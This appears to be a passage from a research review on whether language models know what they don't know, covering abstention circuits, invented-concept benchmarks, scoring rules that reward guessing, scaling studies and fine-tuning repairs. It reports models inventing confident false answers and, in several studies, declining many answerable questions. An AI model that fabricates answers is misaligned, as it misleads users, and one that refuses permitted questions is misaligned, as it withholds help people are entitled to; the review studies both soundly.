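In some settings, but not all, prompting closes the gap between what models represent and how they answer. In Slobodkin and colleagues' experiments, a hint in the prompt made models decline many more questions about a passage. When Wagner told a model to check the premises of questions from CREPE, it challenged sound premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when a hidden-state probe flagged the question tripled the precision of the challenges. The model could follow the instruction but didn't use its internal signal to decide when a challenge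 was justified.

A good detector is not always enough either. Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide when a model should abstain from answering a single question. This worked better than leaving the model alone but worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure. They also tested conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time, with the probe deciding when the model should ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The probe triggered these questions much more precisely than chance, and the models did almost as well at the final task as when the true labels triggered them. But across four models, neither the probe nor the true labels reliably beat letting the model respond normally. The researchers attribute most of the remaining problem to how models use the clarifications they get.

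### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, for the parts that decide between answering and abstaining. They used questions from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, and measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token:

margin = z(best answering token) − z(best abstaining token)

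Here z is the score the model gives a possible next token. Seventeen tokens that tend to begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", count as abstaining, and the rest of the vocabulary counts as answering. A positive margin means answering scores higher than abstaining. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the hidden state, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing every gate open and then while pushing every gate closed. They called a component *commitment-promoting* if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and *abstention-promoting* if its gate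 stayed closed despite the pressure to open. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

They attribute hallucination to a preference for answering that builds up first and a correction that comes too late. Through about the first 80% of the layers, the running total moved towards answering, even on unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. For those questions, the total then swung sharply towards abstention. On the unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept moving towards answering until about 90% of the way through, and then fell too little to make the model abstain. The components that promoted commitment also tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention. This looks different from the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining is the default, but the two studies used different models and measures.

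Moderately strengthening the components, by a factor of up to three, had the expected effects:

| Components strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

In the first row, the models wrongly declined answerable questions about as often as they wrongly answered unanswerable ones, so a late and weak correction can't fully explain the errors. Both interventions also reduced one kind of error but increased the other, as a general change in caution would.

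Deleting the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more often, although it should have made them abstain more. Switches from abstaining to answering far outnumbered the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers deleted the same number of random components.

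The names of the two groups may be part of the problem. The method sorts components by whether their contribution to the margin is higher on answerable or on unanswerable questions, even if that contribution is negative. For example, a component that lowers the margin by 0.1 on answerable questions and by 0.8 on unanswerable ones favours abstention, mostly where abstention is right. The method would still call it commitment-promoting, because its contribution is 0.7 higher on answerable questions. Deleting components like this would make a model answer more, as happened in the experiment. Some of the "commitment" components may therefore allow the model to abstain selectively.

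A similar doubt applies to the most extreme test. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, while strengthening the abstention-promoting ones even a thousandfold didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention signal is too weak to guarantee abstention on its own. But changes this large could make a model write nonsense, which the margin would count as answering because only 17 tokens count as abstaining.

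A small network trained on the components' contributions correctly decided whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone. It cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network trained on random components did little better than the margin, so the gain depends on which components are used. Because the network learned from labelled examples, its success shows that these components contain useful information but doesn't show that the circuit works as the researchers describe.

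### Invented concepts

Questions about invented things are useful because any specific description must be false. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made 62,411 of them by recombining parts of real names and terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a holiday called "Octave of Florian". They kept only names that didn't appear in a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. They used another model to judge whether each reply abstained.

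Whether models accepted invented concepts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Six widely used open models treated invented concepts as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but explained them 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The gap was wider in other models, including GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At its lowest reasoning setting, it accepted only 4.1% of invented terms as real, but gave an answer for 72.7% of them when asked where they came from. A model can have the information it needs to reject a concept and still invent details when the question presupposes that the concept exists.

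This pattern does not hold for every model. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14.3% of invented terms as real, but gave a date for only 0.9% of them. A model could also do well on the existence question by usually answering "no", so Jung and Gonen compared the results with those for real concepts. Most models abstained more on invented concepts than on common ones, but the most cautious models also declined more questions about common concepts.

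Llama 3.1 8B was one of those cautious models, describing invented concepts only 7.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Yet it answered about three-quarters of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. It seems to abstain readily when a name is unfamiliar but not when a question has no settled answer. That would be consistent with familiarity and answerability affecting abstention through separate routes.

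Neither larger size nor specialist training reliably stopped models from explaining invented terms. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. Among three models with extra medical or legal training, one did better than its general counterpart and two did worse.

Jung and Gonen also use invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare real concepts, but only at 0.32 with those for common ones. Models seem to treat invented and rare names similarly, as we would expect if they respond to unfamiliarity. The benchmark is therefore relevant to self-knowledge in the strict sense, but when a model declines to describe "Octave of Florian", this doesn't show that it represents that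 no such holiday exists.

In a hand check of 64 replies that counted as abstentions, 17.2% still contained false information about something related. Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often do better, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain guessing by how developers train and test models, without relying on any particular circuit. Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage before chat training. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could use to infer them. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays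 appear once, such a model will invent at least about 20% of them.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above 0. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only a little. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may end up selecting for guessing.

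A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right should answer, because it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 60% it should abstain, because answering would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. At exactly 75%, the two choices are equal. (The 2025 version of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

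Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly. Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, shows why accuracy alone is misleading. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. O4-mini was more accurate but made nearly four times as many errors. With instructions to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

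GPT-5-mini's abstentions also seem to reflect self-knowledge. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. If those answers stayed the same when it had to guess, only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

Stating the error penalty also helped larger models, but they still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, on SimpleQA. With an error penalty of 1 point, stating the scoring rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. Having it answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed raised the score to 0.30. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below 0 without this consistency check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. The models may have lacked information about which of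 their answers were likely to be wrong, or they may have had it and not used it.

The incentive account explains why a model might guess even with good self-knowledge, but it leaves some of the evidence unexplained. It applies directly only to questions that have a correct answer. No guess about an invented holiday can be right, so the account can explain those answers only if a habit of guessing learned on ordinary questions spreads to impossible ones. That is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it. Incentives shared by the whole field also can't explain why Gemma 3 12B described invented concepts ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between developers' training methods probably matter too.

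## Does self-knowledge grow as models come to know more?

Many researchers start by comparing models of different sizes from one family, because training differs between developers. Larger models usually know more facts, so if self-knowledge is a by-product of factual knowledge, they should also be better at telling which questions they can answer. Whether they are depends a lot on what the researchers measure.

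### A trained estimate of "I know"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, reported clear growth in self-knowledge. The study tested four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly without chat training, and measured self-knowledge in two ways. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer it proposed is correct. P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly.

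A model doesn't produce P(IK) without training. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output, called a value head, which gives one number at the last token of a question. They had the model write 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then trained the head, together with the whole model, to minimise this loss, averaged over the copies:

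loss = −(k/30) × log p − (1 − k/30) × log(1 − p)

Here k is the number of right answers and p is the head's output. The loss is lowest when p equals k/30, so the ideal output for this question is 0.67. The target is how often the model succeeds, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model that names random numbers between 1 and 100 when asked for a composite number in that range will be right about three times in four.

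Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Its AUROC generally rose with model size on all three. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than the model's answers overall, and this advantage also grew with model size.

Even in the largest model, though, P(IK) transferred unevenly. These are the AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model:

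| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and Python |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| LAMBADA story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the head trained on trivia gave low scores to almost everything. Training on more tasks largely fixed this. It also helped on GSM8K, which neither version had seen in training, but the result there, 0.75, was still well below those on the other tasks.

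The growth with size may not all be growth in self-knowledge. The head might learn which questions are hard for any model, and a larger model might learn this better. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models that were about equally capable but had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The effect was small, so general difficulty could explain much of what P(IK) captures. The training also changed the whole model, so the result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than it could predict before training.

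Larger models were better at judging their own answers with P(True), and this result understates their improvement because their answers were also harder to judge. Models of every size separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately when a smaller model had written them. As models improve, their remaining mistakes become more plausible.

### Four Polish models and 504 names

P(IK) mixes familiarity with the subject and the likelihood of a right answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the two separately in four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. The test used 504 names, with 42 famous, 42 obscure but real and 42 invented names in each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). A typical question, translated from Polish, was "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."

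Brzezinka looked for familiarity at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The idea was that recalling a fact should activate a few neurons strongly, while making something up should spread the activity more widely. For neuron i with activation a(i), its share of the activity in a layer is:

p(i) = a(i)² / Σ a(j)²

The *inverse participation ratio* is the sum of the neurons' squared shares of the activity, Σ p(i)². It is 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity, and 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 if four neurons share it equally. A second measure, the entropy of the shares, rises as activity spreads out. Neither measure needs labelled examples, unlike the linear probes that Brzezinka also trained.

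The better of the two unlabelled measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and at every model size. For athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers about each famous name and had another model mark them. The strict count includes only athletes for whom all five answers were fully correct. The lenient count allows harmless omissions and answers that were cut short, but all five answers must still be acceptable.

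| Result for athletes | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous vs invented, best unlabelled measure (AUROC) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Famous vs invented, linear probe (AUROC) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Famous athletes correct, strict marking (of 42) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| Famous athletes correct, lenient marking (of 42) | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |

The smallest model could already distinguish the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, but it didn't describe any of the famous ones correctly five times in a row. It often identified the person and then added an achievement that never happened.

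The familiarity result held up in several checks. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can inflate a score, so Brzezinka repeated the whole search thousands of times with shuffled labels. The shuffled scores rarely exceeded 0.70 to 0.74. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half, the unlabelled measures still scored 0.93 to 0.97.

Invented names might also look strange. Comparing famous athletes with obscure real ones avoids this problem, and the AUROC for that comparison was 0.97 to 1.00. If the signal reflected only familiarity, the AUROC for obscure versus invented athletes should have been near 0.5. It was 0.70 to 0.82, so the form of the names probably contributed something, though the models may also have known a few of the obscure athletes.

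Probes trained on one domain usually worked on the others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The worst cases involved cities, whose questions began with "What is" instead of "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. Probes trained on cities still did somewhat worse on writers.

Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in both the correct and incorrect groups, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. In three of these, the probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels. The highest AUROC came from the 11-billion-parameter model, but its incorrect group had only nine athletes, so the result is weak evidence of a correctness signal.

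Disagreement among the five sampled answers seemed to predict correctness better than the probes did, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, those scores cover all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, so some of this success could come from detecting unfamiliar names. That makes the comparison unfair.

The Bielik models almost never acted on the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds about obscure or invented people, they refused twice and hedged once. Both refusals came from the largest model. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it didn't prevent them. On the same questions, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model didn't refuse all five times for any athlete.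 Bielik's failure to refuse therefore seems more likely to come from its training than from its size or the prompt.

### Why a score near 1 can hide growth

Familiarity is already near its maximum in the smallest model, while factual reliability rises steeply with model size. Brzezinka concludes from this that the two can't reflect the same underlying quantity, but the data don't quite establish that.

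The near-perfect scores come from an easy test, and AUROC can't go above 1. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind d′, the two scores are related by:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a proportion. A d′ of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98, and a d′ of 6 gives one that rounds to 1.00. The separation between famous and invented names could double and raise the AUROC by less than 0.02. The study's margins of error are about 0.03 to 0.06, so it could easily miss that much growth. Brzezinka acknowledges that familiarity may still be growing and that a test would need names with a range of fame.

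The test was harder for the Gemma 4 models because many of the "famous" athletes and musicians are famous mainly in Poland, and Gemma knows less about them. Averaged over the four domains, the AUROC of the unlabelled measures rose from 0.83 in the smaller model to 0.91 in the larger. So familiarity did seem to grow with model size when the test left room for it to grow.

A single quantity could also produce both of the Bielik curves. Suppose recall strength is 0 for invented athletes, while for a famous athlete it is 3 in a small model and 8 in a large one. If recognition requires a strength of 1 and a reliably correct description requires 6, both models will recognise the famous athlete, but only the large one will reliably describe them correctly. The Bielik study is good evidence that a familiarity detector can't substitute for a correctness detector, but it leaves open whether the two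 abilities have a common source.

Small and large models also differ greatly in tests on a wider range of names. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) drew subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three specified facts. A program first checked whether the reply matched the subject's description and then checked the facts. Among replies that attempted an answer, an average of 55% failed the first check in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, compared with 12% in large commercial models. The error rate on the specified facts fell less, from about 52% to 27%.

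In this test, models improved more at getting the subject roughly right than at getting the details right, while recognition in Bielik had almost no room to improve. The comparison is imperfect, because matching a description takes more than recognising a name, and commercial models differ from small open ones in more than size. But it shows how much the choice of names affects the apparent relation between model size and familiarity.

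### From 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026), a study of how models influence one another, compares correctness prediction across model sizes. In the study, models saw that other models disagreed with their answers and could then answer again. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the first answer was right, so to block harmful changes and keep helpful ones, a system would have to know whether the first answer was right. Hu measured how well models' confidence and other signals could separate right first answers from wrong ones.

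The size comparison used Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions:

| Parameters | AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | About chance |
| 7 billion | 0.78 |
| 14 billion | 0.73–0.77 |
| 32 billion | 0.76–0.83 |
| 72 billion | 0.81 (0.67 on TruthfulQA) |

At face value, self-knowledge rises from nothing and then levels off as models get larger. That would be evidence that self-knowledge and factual knowledge vary independently, since factual knowledge usually keeps growing with model size within a family.

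Both the rise and the plateau are uncertain. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored near chance in the size comparison, but in another experiment in the same paper it scored 0.72 on ARC-Challenge and 0.73 on TruthfulQA, using the best of three confidence measures. Hu doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figures are right, most of the initial rise disappears.

The choice of test also matters more than size does. In a separate breakdown, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 on ARC-Challenge and 0.68 on TruthfulQA, while the model ten times its size scored 0.81 and 0.67. These scores don't rise with size, but the largest model made only 9 to 12 errors in each run of 200 ARC-Challenge questions (94% to 95.5% correct), so a few errors could noticeably change its score on that test.

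A larger model's remaining errors may also be harder for it to notice. AUROC doesn't adjust for that, so self-monitoring could improve while AUROC stays flat. The problem is worse on TruthfulQA because it tests common misconceptions, which are false answers that training text strongly supports.

The plateau may therefore reflect the test as much as the models. It also doesn't directly contradict Kadavath and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own success, while Hu's comparison relied on signals the models already produced. Larger models might be better at learning to predict their successes without their ordinary confidence being more informative.

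### Equal accuracy, different error rates

Comparing models that know about the same amount avoids some of these problems. Cacioli compared four small models and found no reliable relation between their accuracy and how informative their confidence was, but larger benchmarks offer more pairs of models to compare.

In KGHaluBench, the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the subject in 38.80% of cases. Llama described the subject wrongly in 30.00% of cases and abstained in 31.20%, while Gemma described it wrongly in 58.67% and abstained in only 2.53%. Robertson and colleagues treat the two models as having equal breadth of knowledge. If they do, the whole difference in hallucination comes from when each model answers and when it abstains.

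But the matching figures show only that the models gave equally many acceptable replies. Llama might have been able to describe some of the subjects it declined. If it had abstained at random, it could have described 38.80/68.80 = 56% of all the subjects, far more than Gemma. Completely random abstention is unlikely, since Llama rarely describes invented concepts. But it also declines questions about common concepts more often than most models, so the two models probably aren't as evenly matched as they seem. The automatic check adds some uncertainty too, because it agreed with human judgements only 79% of the time.

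AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, was designed to reward knowledge and penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The benchmark has three scores:

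accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, whether it gave a wrong answer, gave a partial answer or abstained. The index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

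In the original results, knowing more didn't guarantee fewer false answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so they gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all questions and had index scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16%, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. General ability was also a poor guide, as Llama 3.1 405B, by then an old model, had a better index than newer models that were stronger overall.

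### Caution or better self-knowledge?

A model can easily get a low hallucination rate without any self-knowledge. A model that declines every question has a rate of 0% and an index of 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original results. In an earlier set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, 65%, but MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. That rate is not good evidence that the smaller model understood its own limits best.

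A worked example shows how much caution alone can change the scores. Suppose several models would each get 50 of 100 questions right if they had to answer all of them. They differ in how well they can tell those 50 from the other 50 (their d′) and in how confident they must be before they answer. For simplicity, none gives partial answers.

| Imaginary model | d′ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
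|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker self-knowledge, eager | 1 | 42 | 25 | 33 | 43% | 17 |
| Weaker self-knowledge, cautious | 1 | 25 | 8 | 67 | 11% | 17 |
| Weaker self-knowledge, very cautious | 1 | 8 | 1 | 91 | 1% | 7 |
| Better self-knowledge, eager | 2 | 49 | 25 | 26 | 49% | 24 |

The eager model in the first row answers 84% of the questions it would get right and 50% of those it would get wrong. Raising its threshold lowers these shares to 50% and 16%. The hallucination rate falls from 43% to 11%, although the model is no better at telling which questions it would get right. The model in the last row has much better self-knowledge and the highest hallucination rate. The index correctly ranks that model first, but it gives the cautious and very cautious models different scores even though their self-knowledge is the same.

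The current leaders differ in a similar way. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could answer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% and 11%.

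The remaining figures for two of these models can be calculated from the formulas. If Fable 5.1 is right on 68% of questions and has an index of 46, it must be wrong on 22%, which makes its hallucination rate 22/32, or about 69%. Carbon's index and hallucination rate imply that it is right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable 5.1, which has the most correct answers, therefore makes more than four times as many errors as Carbon, which has the best index.

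Gemini 4 Argon looks even more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 4%. It isn't among the top three on the index, so at that rate it can't have answered much more than 48% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits the model's strong result on a broader index of abilities partly to fewer hallucinations. This reduction is useful, but the hallucination rate can't show how much of it comes from Argon's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

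To separate caution from self-knowledge, we would need to know how many questions each model would get right if it had to answer them all. If the figure were 70% for both Fable 5.1 and Carbon, and partial answers counted as abstentions, Carbon would be answering 84% of the questions it could get right and 15% of the others, for a d′ of about 2.0. Fable 5.1 would be answering 97% and 73% of these groups, for a d′ of about 1.3. Under these assumptions, Carbon is better at telling what it knows.

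If Carbon could answer 85% of the questions correctly, however, its d′ would be only about 1.0, and its low error rate would come mostly from declining questions it could have answered. Such a high score seems unlikely, since no model has scored above 68% on this test. Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 probably isn't due to caution alone, but the leaderboard doesn't include the forced-answer scores that would settle this.

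How often a company's models abstain instead of answering can also change quickly. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the strong positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. About a year later, an Anthropic model leads on accuracy but has a high hallucination rate, and Google's models have the lowest rates. The questions have changed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but such a reversal would be surprising if caution depended only on how much a model knows.

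## Does fine-tuning damage the internal signal or only its expression?

Developers often *fine-tune* a chat model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions. The model may improve in its new field but become worse at admitting ignorance. Fine-tuning might have destroyed the model's internal signal of what it knows, or the signal might have survived but no longer affect replies as it did before. The second problem should be easier to repair, and it would show that a model can have self-knowledge without expressing it.

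### The case that the signal survives

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that fine-tuning damages only the expression of the internal signal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They used both full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The model then did much worse on FalseQA, a test that mixes ordinary questions with ones that rest on false premises.

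Shi and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned model to admit when a question was beyond its knowledge. Its FalseQA score recovered substantially after only 60 gradient updates. They take this speed as a sign that the underlying ability was still there.

They also trained linear probes to tell FalseQA's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model's hidden states had high AUROCs at every layer, and so did probes trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one, so the direction that separates the two kinds of question had hardly moved. This fits a common view, summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), that fine-tuning changes how confidently a model responds more than where it stores facts.

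### Restoring a fifth of the weights

If only the expression is damaged, a small repair might be enough. Shi and colleagues looked for neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) that matter for admitting ignorance but not for the new task. They measured a neuron's importance by how strongly small changes to its weights affect the model's loss, its error on a set of examples:

importance = average of (∂loss / ∂weight)²

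They calculated this once on 128 examples about admitting ignorance and once on 128 examples from the new task, then combined the two:

priority = importance(honesty) × log(importance(honesty) / importance(task))

A neuron with importance 4 for honesty and 1 for the task has a priority of 4 × log 4, or about 5.5. If its importance is 4 for both, its priority is 0.

The method selects the highest-priority half of the neurons in each layer. It then narrows the selection to the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most, which leaves 20% of the weights. It restores these weights to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them slightly because they no longer fit with the other 80%.

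The repair took under four minutes. It raised the model's average F1 score on five tests with unanswerable questions from 52.0 to 72.8, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed (30.7% before, 30.3% after). Shi and colleagues report that it recovered 33.25% of the lost honesty, which would leave about two-thirds of the loss in place. Readers can't check that percentage against the main results table because it omits the original model's scores.

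The gain from Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration depends only partly on which neurons are restored. When Shi and colleagues restored randomly chosen neurons and then made the same kind of adjustment, average F1 still rose to 65.4, achieving almost two-thirds of the full method's gain. The repair also can't show whether fine-tuning damaged the signal or its expression, because restoring old weights should help in either case.

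### More refusals or better-chosen ones?

F1 is a poor measure of whether the repaired model refuses the right questions. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question gets an F1 of 67. One rival method refused nearly every question on FalseQA. It had an F1 of 67.1, and its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions differed by only 2 points.

Shi and colleagues also report that difference for their own method, so both refusal rates can be calculated. The table gives these rates for three of the tests, assuming that half the questions in each are unanswerable. According to *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), the unanswerable questions in FalseQA assume relations that don't exist, those in NEC are about invented concepts, and those in RefuNQ are real questions with nouns replaced by invented ones. Each entry gives the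 value before and after the repair, and d′ measures how well refusals separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

| Test | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% → 89% | 26% → 71% | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| NEC | 24% → 82% | 10% → 46% | 0.57 → 1.01 |
| RefuNQ | 20% → 79% | 3% → 41% | 1.07 → 1.03 |

The repaired model declined far more questions of both kinds. On FalseQA and RefuNQ, it was no better than before at choosing which questions to decline, so the gain in F1 came almost entirely from a lower threshold for declining. That ability clearly improved only on NEC.

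The quick recovery through retraining may have the same explanation. In the main comparison, this kind of retraining raised F1 on FalseQA from 56.5 to 68.6, but the difference between the two refusal rates shrank from 23 to 21 points. If fine-tuning had mainly raised the threshold for declining, we would expect a fast recovery. That would support Shi and colleagues' claim that the damage is shallow, but we would still know little about which signal survived.

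### What the probes could have detected

FalseQA tests answerability, and Wagner found that a probe for answerability may hardly reflect whether a model knows the answer. A probe trained on FalseQA could therefore keep working after fine-tuning even if the model had lost all ability to tell which ordinary questions it would get wrong. This evidence shows that a signal of answerability survives fine-tuning, which is not enough to conclude that self-knowledge survives.

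Even that signal may depend partly on wording. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned pairs of models on right or wrong answers and trained probes to tell their hidden states apart. The probes were almost perfect on the original questions, but their AUROCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Shi and colleagues trained their probes for a different task, but the result shows why probes that score well should also be tested on reworded questions.

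A better experiment would use ordinary factual questions and label each one by whether the model answers it correctly, separately for the original and the fine-tuned model. Some labels would differ between the two models, because fine-tuning teaches some facts and disrupts others. Researchers could then train a probe on the original model and test it on the fine-tuned one, using the questions whose labels changed. The probe's predictions would match the fine-tuned model's labels if the signal were intact, and the original model's labels if it were outdated. If the old probe failed, training a new one on the fine-tuned model would show whether the signal had disappeared or only moved. Comparing questions about equally famous subjects would rule out fame as an explanation. Copying the signal between questions in both models would show whether it affected abstention as strongly after fine-tuning.

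### Training on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to invent answers. They asked a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family each question with ten different prompts, sampled many answers, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

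The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at questions about other facts, in a nearly linear way:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

Stopping training early and replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" each avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning a habit of giving answers that its own knowledge didn't support.

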